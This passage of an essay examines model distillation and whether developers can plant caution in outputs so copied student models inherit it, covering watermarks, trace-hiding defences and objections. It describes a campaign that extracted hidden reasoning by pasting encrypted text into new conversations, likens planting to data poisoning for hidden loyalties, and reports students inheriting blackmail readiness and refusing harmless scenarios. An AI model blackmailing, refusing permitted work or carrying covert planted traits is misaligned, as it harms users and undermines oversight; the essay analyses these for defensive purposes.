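| Bound to safety | High | Low |

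More precisely, let $D$ be the teacher's outputs and let $A$ be any way of editing them and training a student that the imitator can afford. Let $K$ and $S$ measure the student's skill and safety, and let $K_0$ be the skill the imitator could get for the same money without the outputs. The scheme works if, for some safety standard $s$,

$$K(A(D)) > K_0 \;\Rightarrow\; S(A(D)) \ge s \qquad \text{for every affordable } A,$$

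and if at least one $A$ does produce a student with more skill than $K_0$. Without the second condition, useless outputs would qualify.

Antidistillation sampling is a possible starting point. Savani and colleagues note that $\ell$ can measure almost any ability and that the procedure can also lower a loss instead of raising it. A developer could therefore let $\ell$ measure how badly the proxy handles dangerous situations, and favour tokens that reduce it. This might make students trained by careless imitators safer, but it wouldn't make safety inseparable from capability, because someone could later remove the safety without making the student less capable.

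To make a student's capability depend on its safety behaviour, the developer would have to simulate the removal of that behaviour, as TAR does for a model's weights. It would train a proxy student on the outputs, remove the student's safety behaviour, measure the remaining capability and adjust the outputs until little remained. This is harder than TAR's problem because the developer doesn't control the real student's starting weights and the imitator can rewrite the outputs before training. Nobody seems to have built such a scheme, even as a small demonstration.

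Rewriting is probably the main obstacle. A model that can restate a solution without its odd style can also leave out its warnings. Ngo and Chattopadhyay hope to tie their style changes so closely to the task that a rewriter can't separate them, and a developer would have to tie caution to the task just as closely. The only kind of example so far that seems to meet this requirement is the server cleanup, where the agent's checks determine which folders it deletes.

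*Hiding in Plain Sight* suggests where in a trace such checks might work best. Its defence, which altered the sentences where the teacher backtracks, harmed the student much more than altering random sentences did. If students learn a lot from these sentences, a developer could try to write traces in which a safety check makes the teacher change its plan.

### Watermarks as a test case

Developers already plant watermarks in their models' text, which are harmless statistical patterns that readers don't notice but a program can detect. One common kind uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in two at each position and makes the model slightly favour one half. Jiang describes watermarks as a way to identify distilled models afterwards, which works only if the student learns some of the pattern. The trace-rewriting method can also plant a detectable mark this way.

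Suppose the teacher chooses 60% of its tokens from the favoured half, and a student trained on its text chooses 54%. Without a watermark, 10,000 tokens would contain about 5,000 from that half, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50.$$

The student's count of 5,400 is eight standard deviations above the expected count, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the imitator paraphrased the training text first and the student's share fell to 51%, the excess would be only two standard deviations. The developer could still detect the mark with a million tokens, because a 51% share would then be 20 standard deviations above expectation.

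Watermarks therefore show that a developer can deliberately plant a property in text and have it pass to a student, although rewriting the text weakens it. But a watermark can be faint and still work, because the developer can detect it by adding up the pattern over a million tokens. Caution has to affect individual decisions. If an agent is about to delete the wrong folder, it needs to check that time, so a student that is only 1% more likely to check is hardly any safer.

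A student can also acquire an unplanned mark. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* attributes Chinese models' tendency to call themselves Claude to training on Claude's text. The models' developers could easily train this tendency away, so it is a poor watermark for proving where a model's training data came from.

### Withholding the traces

The companies with the most to lose have concentrated on keeping their models' reasoning traces private. OpenAI returns a model's reasoning to developers in encrypted form, so that the model can continue from it later but nobody can read it. In July 2026, users copied this encrypted text into new conversations and had the model write it out as readable text. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that 15,000 suspicious users had taken part by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped them. OpenAI's *Disrupting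 a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, explains that such reasoning can contain information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for the core of the campaign but gave no evidence.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November, with a section on why exact traces matter for cybersecurity. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the main experiment. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries.

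Javaheri and colleagues had found that this advantage almost vanished with further training. Their tests were in mathematics, though, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning may have been too light to close the gap. Students can still learn from summaries. Allouah and colleagues trained students on the summaries that commercial models provide, and the students gained some skill even without any selection for the best summaries.

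OpenAI also made the traces harder to extract. If someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, its system now drops the reasoning that came after that message. Classifiers check whether a model is leaking its reasoning into the commands it sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

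Anthropic similarly no longer lets new accounts edit the messages, tools or instructions around Claude's reasoning, and its help page says that for the newest models this rule covers every account that uses its programming interface. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%.

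That is a large reduction, but what remains could still be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 99%, about 1.5 million would have been left, ten times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Both companies are also measuring their own defences, and imitators have only just begun to respond to those defences.

If a developer hides its model's reasoning traces, a student can't learn caution from them. However, an agent's commands usually have to be visible to the system that carries them out. In the server cleanup, an imitator could still record the agent listing the folders, checking their owners and making a backup. A developer could therefore hide the traces and still teach caution through the agent's actions, though the student would have to infer the reasons for them.

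### What customers lose

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. A trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone who sees it in time can stop the agent before it destroys anything. He accepts that traces aren't always reliable, and Ri and colleagues support this with their finding that most apparent changes of mind had no significant effect on a model's reply. Still, having traces is better than having no warning at all.

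The restrictions also have smaller drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that there are legitimate reasons to edit the context around Claude's reasoning and offers other ways to make some of these edits. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may have to pay for a blocked request even when they get no reply. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a billion requests would have a million wrongly flagged.

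These drawbacks give developers a reason to prefer planting caution in the trace, if it worked. Useful precautions would help customers as well as students, while every method of hiding or spoiling the trace leaves customers with less.

### The case for planting dispositions

The case for planting caution is that distillation will continue, and a developer that can't prevent it can at least try to make the copies safer. *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that copying a model's abilities without its safety measures increases the risk of misuse. Anthropic makes the same complaint about models that other laboratories have already released. Safer copies would benefit, among others, people whose files or health depend on a student model and who had no say in its training.

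A developer's outputs influence students even if the developer leaves them alone. Students trained on Gemini's answers picked up a readiness to blackmail, and students trained on Qwen's picked up denials of documented facts, though apparently nobody intended either. Since a teacher's text will carry some dispositions, the developer arguably has a duty to choose good ones. Most people who copy a model carelessly would probably welcome an agent that breaks fewer things.

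### The case against

One objection is that a developer can't choose exactly what it passes on. Tang and Yen's cautious teachers also passed on some general reluctance to act, and Kini and colleagues' distilled models often declined to judge harmless everyday scenarios. If a popular teacher wrongly treated some medical questions as dangerous, many different companies' students could make the same mistake, and a patient refused by one would get no more help from another.

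Other developers also haven't agreed to this. Those who use false accounts to break a company's rules are in a weak position to complain, but the text spreads beyond them. A university might train a model on public transcripts and end up with behaviour that it didn't choose and doesn't know to look for. Savani and colleagues relate their method to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to a training set to change the resulting model. Once researchers had refined techniques for secretly planting caution, others could use them to plant loyalty to a company or a hidden weakness.

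The most serious objection is that this could give a few companies too much power. Their models write much of the text that other models learn from, so one company's views about politics or acceptable risk could spread to systems that people believe are independent. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes fears in Washington that models learning skills from Chinese models also pick up Chinese values and censorship. CTGT's finance student models did not inherit their teacher's censorship, even though the teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched ones. But Llama did inherit Qwen's denials, so the fear has some basis. Anyone who would object to DeepSeek putting its politics into American models has to explain why an American company may do the same to everyone else's models.

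The answer depends largely on what the developer plants and whether it discloses it. People with almost any set of values would agree that an agent should check which folder a live website uses, but they would not agree on a position on Taiwan. A developer could answer much of the objection about consent by publishing a list of the precautions it writes into its traces, because other developers could then test for them and decide whether to keep them. Unwilling imitators could also use the list to see what to remove. That matters little for a check that helps an agent finish its task, but they could more easily strip out a precaution that protects only other people, such as confirming that a system's owner has given permission.
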